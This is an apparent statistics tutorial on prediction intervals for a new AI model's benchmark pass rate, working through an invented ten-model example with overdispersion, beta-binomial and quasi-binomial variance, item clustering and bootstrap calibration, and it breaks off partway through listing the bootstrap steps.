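# Prediction intervals for a new AI model's benchmark pass rate from earlier models' results

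## What a prediction interval for a pass rate says

A prediction interval is a range, computed from past data, that should contain one future observation with a stated probability. Here, the future observation is a new AI model's pass rate on a benchmark, and the past data are the results of several earlier models on the same benchmark. The pass rate is the share of a benchmark's items that a model answers or completes correctly. An item is one question or task, scored as either a pass or a fail. A suite is a set of items that its makers built and scored together and report as one benchmark.

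The most obvious practical use of these intervals is to reduce the cost of evaluation. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) notes that leading models are now released with scores on 40 or more benchmarks, and that the further tests users run can cost thousands of dollars and take several days. The paper's program, BenchPress, estimates the unmeasured scores and gives each a 90% prediction interval, which helps a team decide which tests it still needs to run.

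Prediction intervals are also useful when a developer or regulator fixes a threshold in advance. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, imagine a rule that sets the point of concern at 25% correct answers on some benchmark, and ask why 24.9% should then count as harmless and 25.1% as risky. They are concerned with the error in a score that has already been measured. Anyone who picks the threshold before the test also faces the problem that models of the same kind can have very different scores.

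A prediction interval can also help flag scores that look wrong. *DualEval* (2026) compares each model's result on each item with the result expected from a fitted statistical model, and treats large departures as possible signs of contamination, leakage or faulty data. A prediction interval is a coarser check of the same kind, applied to the whole suite at once. *Prediction intervals for overdispersed binomial endpoints* (Menssen and Rathjens, 2024) describes a similar practice in toxicology, where laboratories compare the untreated control group in each new study with the control groups of earlier studies and treat a count outside the expected limits as a warning about the new study.

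### Ten scores and the noise of a coin

Suppose ten models have been tested on a 200-item benchmark and an eleventh is about to be tested. The scores below are an invented data set, small enough to check by hand.

| Model, in order of release | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes out of 200 | 104 | 96 | 118 | 110 | 126 | 121 | 142 | 131 | 137 | 155 |
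| Pass rate (%) | 52 | 48 | 59 | 55 | 63 | 60.5 | 71 | 65.5 | 68.5 | 77.5 |

The mean is 124 passes, or 62%, and an obvious guess for the eleventh model is 124. How far off might that be? The simplest answer treats the 200 items as 200 tosses of a biased coin that comes up "pass" with probability 0.62. Even with the coin unchanged, the number of passes would differ from one series of 200 tosses to the next. Statisticians call this binomial variation, and for $n$ independent trials with a common pass rate $\pi$ its variance is

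$$n\pi(1-\pi) = 200 \times 0.62 \times 0.38 = 47.12,$$

which makes the standard deviation about 6.9 passes. The mean of 124 carries some error too, because it comes from only ten series of tosses. If the coin picture is right, the variance of that error is a tenth of 47.12. Adding the two variances, and using the fact that a normal distribution has 95% of its mass within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre, gives

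$$124 \pm 1.96\sqrt{47.12 \times 1.1} \approx 124 \pm 14.1,$$

or about 110 to 138 passes.

This interval is much too narrow. Four of the ten past models used to calculate it fall outside it (96 and 104 below, 142 and 155 above), but only about one model in twenty should fall outside a 95% interval. An evaluator who investigated any score above 138 would have investigated models 7 and 10 because of ordinary variation between models.

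The size of the mismatch is easy to measure. The sample variance of the ten counts is 325.8, and dividing it by the binomial variance gives the dispersion factor,

$$\hat\varphi = \frac{325.8}{47.12} \approx 6.9.$$

The coin would produce a factor of 1 on average. A factor clearly above 1 indicates overdispersion, meaning that the counts vary more than they would if the trials were independent and shared one pass rate. Luck is very unlikely to explain the overdispersion here, because if the same coin generated all ten models' results, the factor would exceed 3.1 in only about one data set in a thousand.

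Overdispersion of this size is common in other fields. In control groups of 50 mice, Menssen and Rathjens report dispersion factors of up to roughly four for malignant tumours. In cell cultures with 18,000 cells per group, the factor ranged from about 10 to the hundreds, partly because differences between groups raise it more when each group contains more trials.

Menssen and Rathjens also tested the np-chart, a standard quality-control tool that doesn't allow for overdispersion. Its limits are the mean plus or minus two or three binomial standard deviations, which is almost the interval above but without the factor of 1.1. (On the invented scores, the two-deviation limits would also exclude model 4, with its 110 passes, and so miss half of the past models.) They simulated 5,000 data sets for each of many combinations of group number, event rate and overdispersion, and recorded the coverage,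 meaning the share of data sets in which the limits contained the new observation. With almost no overdispersion, the chart's coverage was close to the intended 95%. As overdispersion grew, coverage fell below 60% in the simulations modelled on the mice and below 20% in those modelled on the cells. By a rough calculation, the range from 110 to 138 will contain only about 55% of later models if they scatter around the mean as widely as the ten invented ones did.

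### Models as draws from a distribution

The coin-toss comparison fails because the 2,000 item results are clustered rather than independent. A cluster is a group of observations more alike than observations from different groups, and here each model's 200 results form one. Someone who has seen model 10 pass three quarters of the first hundred items can better predict how it will do on the second hundred. Luettgau and colleagues warn that analyses which ignore such clustering overstate effects and lead to overconfident conclusions.

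The usual fix is to assume that each model has its own true pass rate, the rate it would reach over unlimited similar items, and to describe how those rates vary. A random effect is a cluster's (here, a model's) deviation from the overall mean, treated as a draw from a distribution. Several families of distribution are suitable. In the beta-binomial model, for instance, the pass rates follow a beta distribution.

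Calling a new model a "draw" may seem odd, because a laboratory builds it deliberately, with the previous model's weaknesses in mind. Medical statisticians met the same objection long ago in meta-analysis, the pooling of results from separate studies, because researchers also design each trial in the light of earlier ones. In *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009) reject the idea that studies are sampled from a population of studies. In their view, the method instead requires a judgement that the studies are similar enough to be exchangeable, meaning that the joint distribution of their results stays the same when the studies are reordered. Less formally, the analyst expects the results to differ but has no grounds, before seeing them, for saying which will be higher.

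Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025) take a similar approach to AI in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*. They build prediction intervals for language models not yet evaluated and give each model family a random effect, but they describe the families as a working grouping, not a probability sample of all possible families.

In the running example, exchangeability means that an evaluator can learn nothing about the new model's score from its being eleventh in the list. This is a strong assumption for models listed in order of release, and the invented scores already cast doubt on it because they mostly rise from left to right. The calculations that follow still assume exchangeability, because without some such link between the models, the ten old scores couldn't be used to predict the new one.

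### Why more models do not shrink the range to a point

Readers of benchmark reports are more likely to have seen a confidence interval, which is a range for a fixed unknown quantity, in this case the average pass rate of all models of this kind. The standard deviation of the ten counts is 18.05, so the standard error of their mean is $18.05/\sqrt{10} \approx 5.7$ passes. With the multiplier for ten observations, 2.26, the 95% confidence interval is 124 ± 12.9, or roughly 111 to 137 passes.

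That range is nearly the same as the binomial-only range, but only by coincidence. The binomial-only range describes the luck of a single run through the suite, while this one describes the error in an average. Neither is a sound range for the eleventh score.

The contrast with a prediction interval is clearest when the number of past models, $k$, grows. If $\bar y$ is the mean count, $s$ the standard deviation of the counts and $t$ the multiplier that suits $k$, the textbook formulas are

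$$\text{confidence: } \bar y \pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{k}} \qquad\qquad \text{prediction: } \bar y \pm t\,s\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{k}}.$$

With the mean and the spread held at their present values, they give these half-widths:

| Past models | Confidence interval for the mean | Prediction interval for the next score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | ± 12.9 passes | ± 42.8 passes |
| 40 | ± 5.8 | ± 37.0 |
| 100 | ± 3.6 | ± 36.0 |
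| 1,000 | ± 1.1 | ± 35.4 |

Data from a thousand models would estimate the average to within about one pass either way, but would improve the forecast very little. The 1 under the root represents the new model's own departure from the average, which remains however many earlier models are included. With ten models, the prediction interval runs from about 81 to 167, which is uncomfortably wide, but all ten past scores lie inside it. The right-hand column is a first approximation because it treats the counts as normally distributed and ignores the score limits of 0 and 200.

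Medicine has used both kinds of interval for longer, and people there often confuse them. In *Interpretation of random effects meta-analyses*, Riley, Higgins and Deeks (2011) looked at 44 reviews that had pooled trials with a random-effects method and found none that correctly interpreted the pooled figure as an average of differing effects. They illustrate the difference between the intervals with ten hypothetical trials of a blood-pressure drug, where negative numbers mean benefit. The confidence interval for the average effect is −0.48 to −0.18, which is entirely beneficial. The prediction interval for the effect in one new setting is −0.76 to 0.09, so the drug may have no effect in some settings.

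This pattern is not rare. *Plea for routinely presenting prediction intervals in meta-analysis* (IntHout, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2016) covers 479 meta-analyses that found a statistically significant average effect and showed some variation between studies. In 72.4% of them, the 95% prediction interval included the value for no effect.

Higgins and colleagues compared eight real trials that agreed closely with eighty invented trials whose results varied widely. They chose the invented results so that both sets had the same mean and standard error, and therefore the same confidence interval. But a doctor could predict the result of the next trial much more precisely from the first set than from the second.

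### What the 95% refers to

The stated probability describes how often the procedure succeeds over many repetitions. In each round, we would draw ten models, compute an interval from their scores, and check whether an eleventh model's score falls inside it. Over thousands of rounds, each with eleven new models, a correct 95% method would succeed about 95% of the time. *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* (Matrai, Koi and colleagues, 2024) defines the interval by this average coverage, and shows that the share of the distribution of future results contained in any single interval may be well above or below 95%.

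With only ten past scores, the coverage of the interval can vary considerably from one round to another. If the counts follow a normal distribution, then in one round out of ten the ten models' standard deviation will, by chance, be less than 68% of the true value. The interval from such a round contains fewer than 90% of future scores, however well it is centred, and an evaluator could not detect the problem from the ten scores alone. Other rounds produce intervals that contain nearly all future scores, which brings the average coverage back up to the stated level. Matrai and colleagues conclude that a prediction interval from a small number of studies supports no reliable conclusion. That seems too severe for an evaluator who has to plan with whatever scores exist, but it is a good reason not to treat a result two passes beyond the limit as a discovery. It is not a reason to use the binomial-only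 interval, because even the average coverage of that interval is wrong.

### Where the width comes from

The range for the eleventh score has to account for noise in that score, differences between models, and error in the estimated mean and spread. Most of these amounts are easy to separate for the invented data.

The binomial part of the variance, about 47, is the noise in the new score. Whether the interval should include it depends on what is being predicted. Higgins and colleagues point out that predicting the true effect in a new study is usually more relevant than predicting the result it will report, since the reported result also depends on the study's size. An evaluator predicting the count out of 200 needs to include the noise term.

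Subtracting 47 from the observed variance of 326 leaves 279 for real differences between models. That is a standard deviation of nearly 17 passes, or 8.4 percentage points in the true pass rate. Riley and colleagues observe that study results would still vary even if every study were infinitely large, and models' pass rates would likewise still vary on an infinitely long test. With 2,000 items instead of 200, the standard deviation of a new model's pass rate would fall only from 9.0 percentage points to 8.4.

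The error in the estimated mean adds a tenth of 326, about 33, to the variance. This is the part that data from more models would reduce. The variances sum to roughly 358, so the standard deviation of the forecast error is 18.9 passes, compared with 7.2 if each pass or failure is treated as a coin flip.

That sum can't include error in the estimated spread, because that error affects the size of the terms themselves. Ten scores give only a rough estimate of how widely models vary. If the counts are normally distributed, a 95% confidence interval for their true standard deviation runs from about 12 passes to about 33. This uncertainty is why the multiplier for ten models is 2.26 instead of 1.96.

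## Choosing what to predict and preparing the scores

The interval from 81 to 167 passes forecasts the result of an eleventh model that takes the same 200 items as the first ten, under the same conditions. An evaluator may need to predict something else, such as the score on a benchmark whose makers have replaced the items since the last release, or on a suite that the evaluator has built and no model has taken yet. Each target needs its own interval, so the evaluator has to choose the target before choosing a formula.

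### Three targets

When the new model is tested on the same items as the earlier models, the forecast error comes from differences between models, chance variation in the new run, and error in the estimated mean and spread. Item difficulty adds no further error because the earlier scores already reflect it.

Fresh items from the same suite add a risk, since they may happen to be easier or harder than the old ones. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in 2026 by NIST, the US standards institute, makes the same distinction for models that have already taken a test. It separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the benchmark's own items, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they allow for the selection of items, so two models can differ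 significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

A score on a new suite is the hardest target to predict. The new suite's average difficulty may be very different from the old one's, and models that do well on one suite may do badly on another. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) measured the second effect on four safety benchmarks, running each model in four scaffolds (the software that wraps a model and manages its prompts and tools). Among the five models with complete results, the interaction between model and benchmark made up about 59% of the random variance. Five models are too few to estimate this share precisely, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model will keep its rank on a new suite. Ten scores from a single suite can't show how much suites differ, so predicting a score on a new suite requires earlier results from several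 suites.

One way to distinguish the targets is by which conditions will change next time. In generalizability theory, a branch of measurement statistics, a condition is random if the conclusion should extend beyond the cases tested and fixed if it should not. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models as raters, advises treating models as random for general inferences about competent models and as fixed when a specific set is in use. A forecast for an untested model must treat models as random. Items are fixed if the new model will take the same ones and random if it will take new ones. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) instead treats models as fixed and questions as random, because its purpose is to rank models that have already taken the test. Software written for that purpose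 would need changes to produce a prediction interval for a new model.

| Source of variation | Same items | Fresh items, same suite | New suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model's departure from the average | yes | yes | yes |
| Luck in the new model's run | yes | yes | yes |
| Error in the estimated mean and spread | yes | yes | yes |
| Choice of items | no | yes | yes |
| Difference in average difficulty between suites | no | no | yes |
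| Model's particular strength or weakness on the new suite | no | no | yes |

### Shared items of unequal difficulty

The coin comparison gave every item the same chance of a pass, 0.62. Real items differ. Suppose that a model of average strength passes 100 of the items with probability 0.95 and the other 100 with probability 0.29. It still expects 95 + 29 = 124 passes. But if it took the same 200 items again and again, the variance of its count would be

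$$\sum_i p_i(1-p_i) = 100(0.95)(0.05) + 100(0.29)(0.71) \approx 25.3,$$

where $p_i$ is the chance of passing item $i$. The textbook binomial formula gives 47.1, almost twice as much.

The reason is that an item with an extreme pass probability contributes little luck. If a model were certain to pass 124 items and certain to fail the other 76, it would score exactly 124 every time. Tang and Tang (2019), in *The Poisson binomial distribution*, a survey of counts of this kind, give the general relation:

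$$\sum_i p_i(1-p_i) = n\bar p(1-\bar p) - \sum_i (p_i-\bar p)^2.$$

The last term measures how much the items vary in difficulty, and here it is $200 \times 0.33^2 \approx 21.8$. It is never negative, so the binomial formula gives the largest possible variance for a given average pass rate.

Measured difficulties are about as uneven as those in the two-block example. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that a beta distribution with parameters $p$ and $1-p$, where $p$ is the model's average pass rate, fits the pass probabilities of individual items well. In that distribution, half of the binomial variance comes from differences between items and half from luck on each item. For a 62% model on 200 items, the luck would have a variance of 23.6, close to the 25.3 above. The split still has to be estimated from data, because it can differ between suites with the same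 average pass rate. NIST tested models that averaged roughly 83% on each of two sets of reasoning problems. On one set, made up of questions about small tables, the models' results varied less between attempts at the same item but more between items than on the other set.

None of this changes the interval, which is still 81 to 167. Unequal items only change how the observed variance of 326 divides between real differences and luck, from 279 and 47 to about 300 and 25. A new model's score on the same items varies for both reasons, so the forecast needs only the total variance, which can be calculated directly from the scores. Any common effect of the items cancels because all the models took the same ones.

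The cancellation does affect the dispersion factor, which is measured relative to the binomial variance. Ten models of identical strength taking the two-block suite would have an expected factor of about 0.54 (25.3/47.1). A beta-binomial distribution can't produce a factor below 1, so the scores of very similar models may vary less than that method allows.

Models seem to agree, at least partly, on which items are hard. Wang found that, on coding and mathematics benchmarks, models with similar overall scores also did similarly on individual questions. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) predicted each item's difficulty for one group of models from the results of one to ten models outside that group, and found a positive association on every benchmark. Mandujano Reyes compared six models of about seven billion parameters on the same 1,497 questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Including a term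 for each question cut the standard error of a difference between two models from 1.57 to 1.30 percentage points.

### When the items or their number change

Once the new model takes different items, the split between luck and real differences matters. Suppose an evaluator gives it only 50 of the 200 items to save money. The real differences between models' pass rates stay the same size, while luck grows. If the evaluator picks 25 easy and 25 hard items, the standard deviation of the new pass rate is about 10.0 percentage points with the correct split and 10.8 with the binomial one, compared with 9.0 for the full suite. If the evaluator picks the 50 at random, the binomial split gives the right answer, because random selection adds back exactly the variance that unequal difficulty removed. An evaluator who has the earlier models' results item by item can do better by rescoring those models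 on the chosen 50 and returning to the same-items target.

If the new model is tested on 200 fresh items, the forecast must include the variance from the choice of items twice, once for the new items and once for the old. If the benchmark's makers draw items at random from a pool that is half easy and half hard, the expected number of passes has a variance of 21.8 across draws. The new items may be unusually easy or hard. The old items may have been too, which would have shifted all ten earlier scores together and made their mean too high or too low. Testing more models on the old items would not reduce that error. Adding 2 × 21.8 to the earlier forecast variance of 358 gives 402, and the interval's half-width grows from about 43 passes to about 45 if the multiplier stays the same.

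The increase is small because the invented models differ so much in strength. For models of nearly equal strength, the choice of items could be the largest source of forecast error.

Estimating the 21.8 requires item-level results. With several attempts per item, an evaluator can calculate how much the average results vary between items, then subtract the part due to luck in a limited number of attempts. Wang's formulas can also be used when each model made only one attempt. Two models' luck on an item is independent, so any covariance between their results across items must come from difficulty they share. Averaging that covariance over pairs of models and multiplying by the number of items gives the variance needed here. Ten total scores alone would not be enough, because a shift that affects every total equally doesn't change their spread.

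### Items that come in groups

So far we have treated each item as a separate draw from the pool. In many suites, however, several questions refer to one passage, or several prompts are versions of one template. A model that misunderstands a passage is likely to miss more than one of its questions, so a second question on the same passage adds less information than a question on a new one.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought the usual correction, the clustered standard error, from the social sciences to language-model testing. For a model's average score $\bar s$ on $n$ items, it is

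$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{SE^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c\sum_i\sum_{j\ne i}(s_{i,c}-\bar s)(s_{j,c}-\bar s)}.$$

Here $SE$ is the ordinary standard error and $s_{i,c}$ is the score on item $i$ of cluster $c$. The sum runs over every pair of items in the same cluster. It is positive when paired items tend to pass or fail together and close to zero when their scores are uncorrelated.

Miller computed both errors for Anthropic's models on two reading benchmarks, DROP and RACE-H, and on MGSM, which contains the same math problems in several languages. The last column below is the intraclass correlation, $\rho$, that would produce each ratio if all clusters in a benchmark were the same size.

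| Benchmark | Items | Clusters | Ordinary error (points) | Clustered error (points) | Ratio | Implied ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | 0.54 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | 0.28 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | 0.09 |

Mandujano Reyes obtained average ratios of about 1.4, 1.6 and 2.1 in simulations with 250 clusters and increasingly strong clustering. In an earlier version of that experiment, the software estimated the cluster variance of weakly clustered pass-or-fail data as zero. An estimate of zero from such software is therefore weak evidence that the items are independent.

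For clusters of equal size $m$, the correction multiplies the variance by $1+(m-1)\rho$. Suppose the 200 items were five questions on each of 40 passages, with $\rho = 0.2$. The factor would be 1.8, and the variance of one model's count over fresh passages would rise from 47.1 to 84.8. Luck within a run still accounts for 25.3 of that, and the choice of passages accounts for the other 59.5. The passage variance again enters the forecast twice, which makes the half-width about 49 passes. When the new model is tested on the same passages, clustering requires no extra term, for the same reason that unequal difficulty requires none.

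### Small samples

Miller's formula relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results is approximately normal. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested how many results this approximation needs. They drew 100 true pass rates at random between 0 and 1, and for each rate they simulated 200 data sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items). They repeated the simulation five times and measured the coverage of several kinds of interval.

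With 100 independent items, the normal-theory 95% interval had 92.5% coverage. An exact calculation under the same design gives coverage of about 77% for ten items and 50% for three. Much of this shortfall comes from perfect and zero scores, where the formula gives a standard error of zero and therefore an interval with no width.

In the clustered version of the experiment, Bowyer and colleagues generated the results in steps:

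$$\theta \sim \text{Beta}(1,1), \quad d \sim \text{Gamma}(1,1), \quad \theta_t \sim \text{Beta}(d\theta,\, d(1-\theta)).$$

The model's overall pass rate is $\theta$, and its pass rate on cluster $t$ is $\theta_t$. The cluster rates are closer together when $d$ is larger. The number of passes in a cluster follows a beta-binomial distribution. Neither the ordinary nor the clustered normal-theory interval reached its stated coverage in small samples.

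Their alternative fits the beta-binomial distribution itself. A program draws many pairs of $\theta$ and $d$ from the starting distributions and weights each pair by how probable it makes the observed counts. It then resamples the pairs using those weights, and the middle 95% of the resampled $\theta$ values form the interval. In the clustered experiment, only this method had the right coverage at every size.

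The comparison favours the winning method because the simulated data came from exactly the distributions that the method starts from. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated data from other starting distributions, the method's coverage generally still matched or exceeded that of the normal-theory intervals. The simulated clustering is also strong. The correlation within a cluster is $1/(1+d)$, or about 0.59 at the median $d$, which is higher than any of the three correlations implied by Miller's figures.

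These intervals estimate the true pass rate of a model that has already been tested, so they don't forecast a new model's pass rate. The warning about small samples still applies to forecasts, because ten earlier models provide only ten clusters, no matter how many items each model answered.

### Prompts with no labels

Bowyer's method requires the evaluator to know which items belong together, but lists of attack prompts often lack such labels. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, infer the groups from the text. They first convert each prompt to an embedding, a list of numbers that places prompts of similar meaning near each other. All 15 benchmarks or parts of benchmarks they examined were above 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 means randomly scattered points and 1 means strong clustering. History questions from the MMLU benchmark were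 highest, at 0.90.

The statistical model treats the number of groups as unknown, with a starting guess of about half the number of prompts. For each possible number, an algorithm groups the prompts by similarity, and the model assigns every prompt in a group the same success probability. The method gives more weight to groupings that fit the results better. The overall score is the plain average over groups, so ten versions of one attack together count as much as a single unusual attack.

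Llewellyn and colleagues applied this to two small language models, Pythia-2.8B and Mamba-2.8B, using four sets of attacks from Garak, a security-testing tool, with 25 runs of each combination. It cut the average error in predicting held-out results by 4% to 73% compared with methods that ignored the groups. They estimate that current approaches can overstate the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. For one set of attacks, the gap between the two models narrowed from success rates of 31% and 21% with simple averages to 26% and 24% with grouped estimates.

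The method averages over groups, but a published pass rate normally counts every item equally, so a forecast of that rate must do the same, even if the group average describes the model's weakness better. The method also doesn't account for the variation from drawing new groups. This helps explain why several of its intervals are narrower than the simple ones, even though it counts fewer independent prompts. Its intervals suit the existing prompts but are too narrow for a new set. The inferred groups are still useful as cluster labels in Miller's formula.

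### Preparing the table of scores

The raw table should have one row for each combination of model and setup. The setup is everything besides the model that can change the score, including the prompt, the tools, the reasoning effort (how much computation the model may spend before it answers) and the harness (the software that presents the items and grades the answers). Zeng and Papailiopoulos, whose public score matrix mixes many setups, note that repeat runs with identical prompts can differ by 1 to 3 points and that changing the harness can move a score by more than 5. On the 200-item suite, 5 points is 10 passes. If the table omits the harness, the estimated spread between models will include that difference.

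The number of attempts needs its own column, together with the rule for combining them. Averaging four attempts per item leaves the expected score at 62% and cuts the variance from luck from 25.3 to 6.3, which hardly affects the forecast. But if an item counts as passed when any of four independent attempts succeeds, the pass probability of the hard items in the two-block example rises from 0.29 to 0.75, and the expected score rises to 87%. Scores under the two rules therefore don't belong in the same calculation.

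Sampling temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary between attempts, also belongs in the table. Miller warns against lowering it to reduce noise. In Miller's example with true-or-false questions, the chances of a correct answer are spread evenly between one third and 1, so the expected score is 67%. At temperature zero the model always gives its more likely answer, and the expected score rises to 75%.

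For the calculation, the evaluator should normally keep one row per model, using the setup closest to the one planned for the new model. Near-duplicates, such as two effort levels of one model or a release with a minor update, need merging because the calculation would treat them as extra evidence about the spread. If the table also contained two variants of model 5, with 125 and 127 passes, the half-width of the forecast would fall from 43 passes to 37, although nobody had tested another independent model. Adding two variants of model 10, the strongest, with 153 and 157 passes, would instead raise the centre from 124 to 129 and the upper limit from 167 to 176.

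Each score also needs a label for its source. Zeng and Papailiopoulos caution that vendors' own scores may be more favourable than independent reproductions. A forecast of an independent test should therefore use independent scores where enough exist. Where a model has only a vendor's score, forecasters can roughly estimate the difference from models that have both kinds.

Missing scores need the same scrutiny, because developers choose which results to publish. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that popular models on popular benchmarks are over-represented in public records. The problem is more serious if a developer leaves out a benchmark because the result was poor. Suppose the developers of the ten invented models had published only scores of at least 60%. Six scores would remain, with a mean of 135 passes, and the same formula would give an interval of about 101 to 169. The lower limit would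 be 20 passes higher, and the interval would be narrower even though it is based on fewer scores.

An evaluator can't detect this kind of selection from the published scores alone, but can list the models with no score, look for independent results on them, and check whether those are lower than the published ones. If no independent results exist, the evaluator can run a few of the missing models, starting with those that did poorly on related suites.

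## Computing an interval with the beta-binomial model

The interval from 81 to 167 passes is based on a normal distribution for the AI models' pass counts, and its formula works only if every model answered the same number of items. The beta-binomial model has neither restriction. It describes a pass count as a whole number between 0 and the number of items, and it has a separate parameter for how much the AI models differ.

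### The model and its variance

Each AI model $j$ has a true pass rate $\pi_j$, drawn from a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1. The AI model then passes each of its $n_j$ items independently with that probability:

$$\pi_j \sim \text{Beta}(a, b), \qquad Y_j \sim \text{Bin}(n_j, \pi_j).$$

The average pass rate is $\pi = a/(a+b)$. A larger sum $a+b$ means that the AI models' true pass rates are closer together. Statisticians usually restate this sum as the intraclass correlation, $\rho = 1/(1+a+b)$, which is the correlation between the same AI model's results on two items.

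The variance of a count has two parts. The true rates have variance $\pi(1-\pi)\rho$, which contributes $n^2\pi(1-\pi)\rho$ to the count. The luck within a run contributes the average of $n\pi_j(1-\pi_j)$ over all AI models, and for a beta distribution this is $n\pi(1-\pi)(1-\rho)$. Adding them gives

$$\text{var}(Y) = n\pi(1-\pi)\,[1+(n-1)\rho].$$

The factor in square brackets is the dispersion factor $\varphi$. It equals 1 when $\rho$ is zero and otherwise grows with the number of items.

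The ten invented scores are enough to estimate $\rho$. *predint*, a free package for the statistical language R, does this in a routine documented as *Estimation of the binomial proportion and the intra class correlation*, which follows a method by Lui, Mayer and Eckhardt. The routine compares a mean square $B$ for the variation between models with a mean square $W$ for the variation within them. For suites of equal size,

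$$\hat\rho = \frac{B-W}{B+(n-1)W} = \frac{1.6289-0.2294}{1.6289+199\times 0.2294} \approx 0.0296.$$

That corresponds to $a \approx 20.3$ and $b \approx 12.5$. The standard deviation of the true rates is $\sqrt{0.62\times 0.38\times 0.0296}$, or about 8.4 percentage points, which agrees with the earlier figure from subtracting the binomial variance from the observed variance. Over 200 items, even a correlation as small as 0.03 multiplies the binomial variance by $1+199\times 0.0296 \approx 6.9$.

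### A constant factor or one that grows with the suite

The quasi-binomial model is simpler. It specifies no distribution for the true rates and just multiplies the binomial variance by a constant:

$$\text{var}(Y) = n\pi(1-\pi)\,\varphi.$$

If every model takes the same number of items, $1+(n-1)\rho$ is itself a constant, so the two models have the same variance. On the running example both give a factor of about 6.9. (The two estimates differ in the second decimal, 6.91 against 6.89, because the programs compute them differently.)

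The models give different results when the suites differ in length. The next table applies the estimates from the 200-item suite to a shorter suite and a longer one.

| Items | Beta-binomial factor | Standard deviation of the pass rate, beta-binomial | Standard deviation of the pass rate, quasi-binomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.5 | 11 points | 18 points |
| 200 | 6.9 | 9 points | 9 points |
| 2,000 | 60 | 8 points | 3 points |

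The quasi-binomial figures are implausible for both large and small suites. If models' true rates differ by 8.4 points on a 200-item suite, observed scores on a similar 2,000-item suite can't have a spread of only 3 points. For a new model that takes a 50-item suite, the quasi-binomial formula with the multiplier 2.26 gives an impossible upper limit of almost 52 passes. The beta-binomial limits are about 18 and 44.

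According to *Prediction Intervals* (Menssen, 2025), the manual for *predint*, the package simulates quasi-binomial data by drawing true rates from a beta distribution with $a+b = (n-\varphi)/(\varphi-1)$, where $n$ is the group's size. If $\varphi$ is held constant at 6.9, this sum is about 7 for a 50-item suite and 337 for a 2,000-item one, so the models' true rates would have to differ much more on the short suite than on the long one.

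A constant factor can be right for a different kind of clustering. If all models are equally able but each suite consists of passages with five questions each, the variance grows by the same factor whether the suite has 10 passages or 400. For differences between models, the beta-binomial model is better when the numbers of items differ, and the choice matters little when they are equal.

### The uncalibrated intervals

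Menssen and Rathjens, in the published version of their paper (2025), start from an ordinary normal-theory interval. They add the variance of the new count to the variance of the estimated mean, take the square root, and multiply by 1.96. With $n^*$ for the new model's number of items and $N$ for the total number of past item results, here 2,000, the quasi-binomial interval is

$$n^*\hat\pi \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat\varphi\, n^*\hat\pi(1-\hat\pi) + \frac{\hat\varphi\, n^{*2}\hat\pi(1-\hat\pi)}{N}}.$$

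For the invented scores, the terms under the square root are 325.8 and 32.6, so the interval is 124 ± 37.1, or about 87 to 161. Replacing 1.96 with 2.26, the value from the t distribution with nine degrees of freedom, gives 81 to 167 again, because the textbook formula and the quasi-binomial one are the same calculation when all suites have the same size.

The published beta-binomial formula gives a different answer:

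$$n^*\hat\pi \pm 1.96\sqrt{n^*\hat\pi(1-\hat\pi)[1+(n^*-1)\hat\rho] + \frac{n^{*2}\hat\pi(1-\hat\pi)}{N} + \frac{N-1}{N}\,n^{*2}\hat\pi(1-\hat\pi)\hat\rho}.$$

The three terms are 324.7, 4.7 and 278.8, and the interval runs from about 76 to 172. It is 22 passes wider than the quasi-binomial interval, although both use the same ten scores and the same spread.

The extra width comes from the last two terms, which are meant to cover the error in the estimated mean. Together they equal the variance of an average over one cluster of $N$ items, so the formula treats the 2,000 past results as if a single AI model had produced them all. Ten separate models give much more information about the average than one. The variance of their mean count is a tenth of one count's variance, or about 32.5, but the formula uses 283.5. Using 32.5 instead brings the interval back to 87 to 161.

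More data would not remove the discrepancy. With a thousand past models, the last term would still be about 279, because its formula doesn't include the number of clusters. A related method for counts without an upper limit, such as bacterial colonies on a dish, doesn't have this problem. *Prediction intervals for overdispersed Poisson data* (Menssen, Dammann and colleagues, 2024) gives formulas for the error of the mean that divide by the number of clusters.

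Menssen advises against applying the uncalibrated formula to real data. The package instead uses it as the starting point for a calibration that also corrects the interval's width.

### Bootstrap calibration

Even with the right error term, the multiplier 1.96 has two faults. It takes no account of the error in the estimated spread, which is large with ten models. It also makes the interval symmetrical, while a beta-binomial distribution leans to one side unless the average is 50%. Menssen and Rathjens replace it with two multipliers, one for each limit, and find them by simulation. This parametric bootstrap draws artificial data sets from the fitted model and tests the interval on them. For the running example the steps are:

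1. Estimate $\pi$ and $\rho$ from the ten scores (0.62 and 0.0296).
2. Simulate 10,000 artificial histories. For each one, draw ten true rates from the fitted beta distribution and then ten counts out of 200.
3. For each history, draw one more count in the same way, to stand for the eleventh model.
4. Re-estimate $\pi$ and $\rho$ from each history's ten counts, and compute the standard error of prediction (the square root in the formula) from those estimates.
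5. Choose a trial multiplier $q_l$ and compute a lower limit for every history, its expected count minus $q_l$ standard errors.
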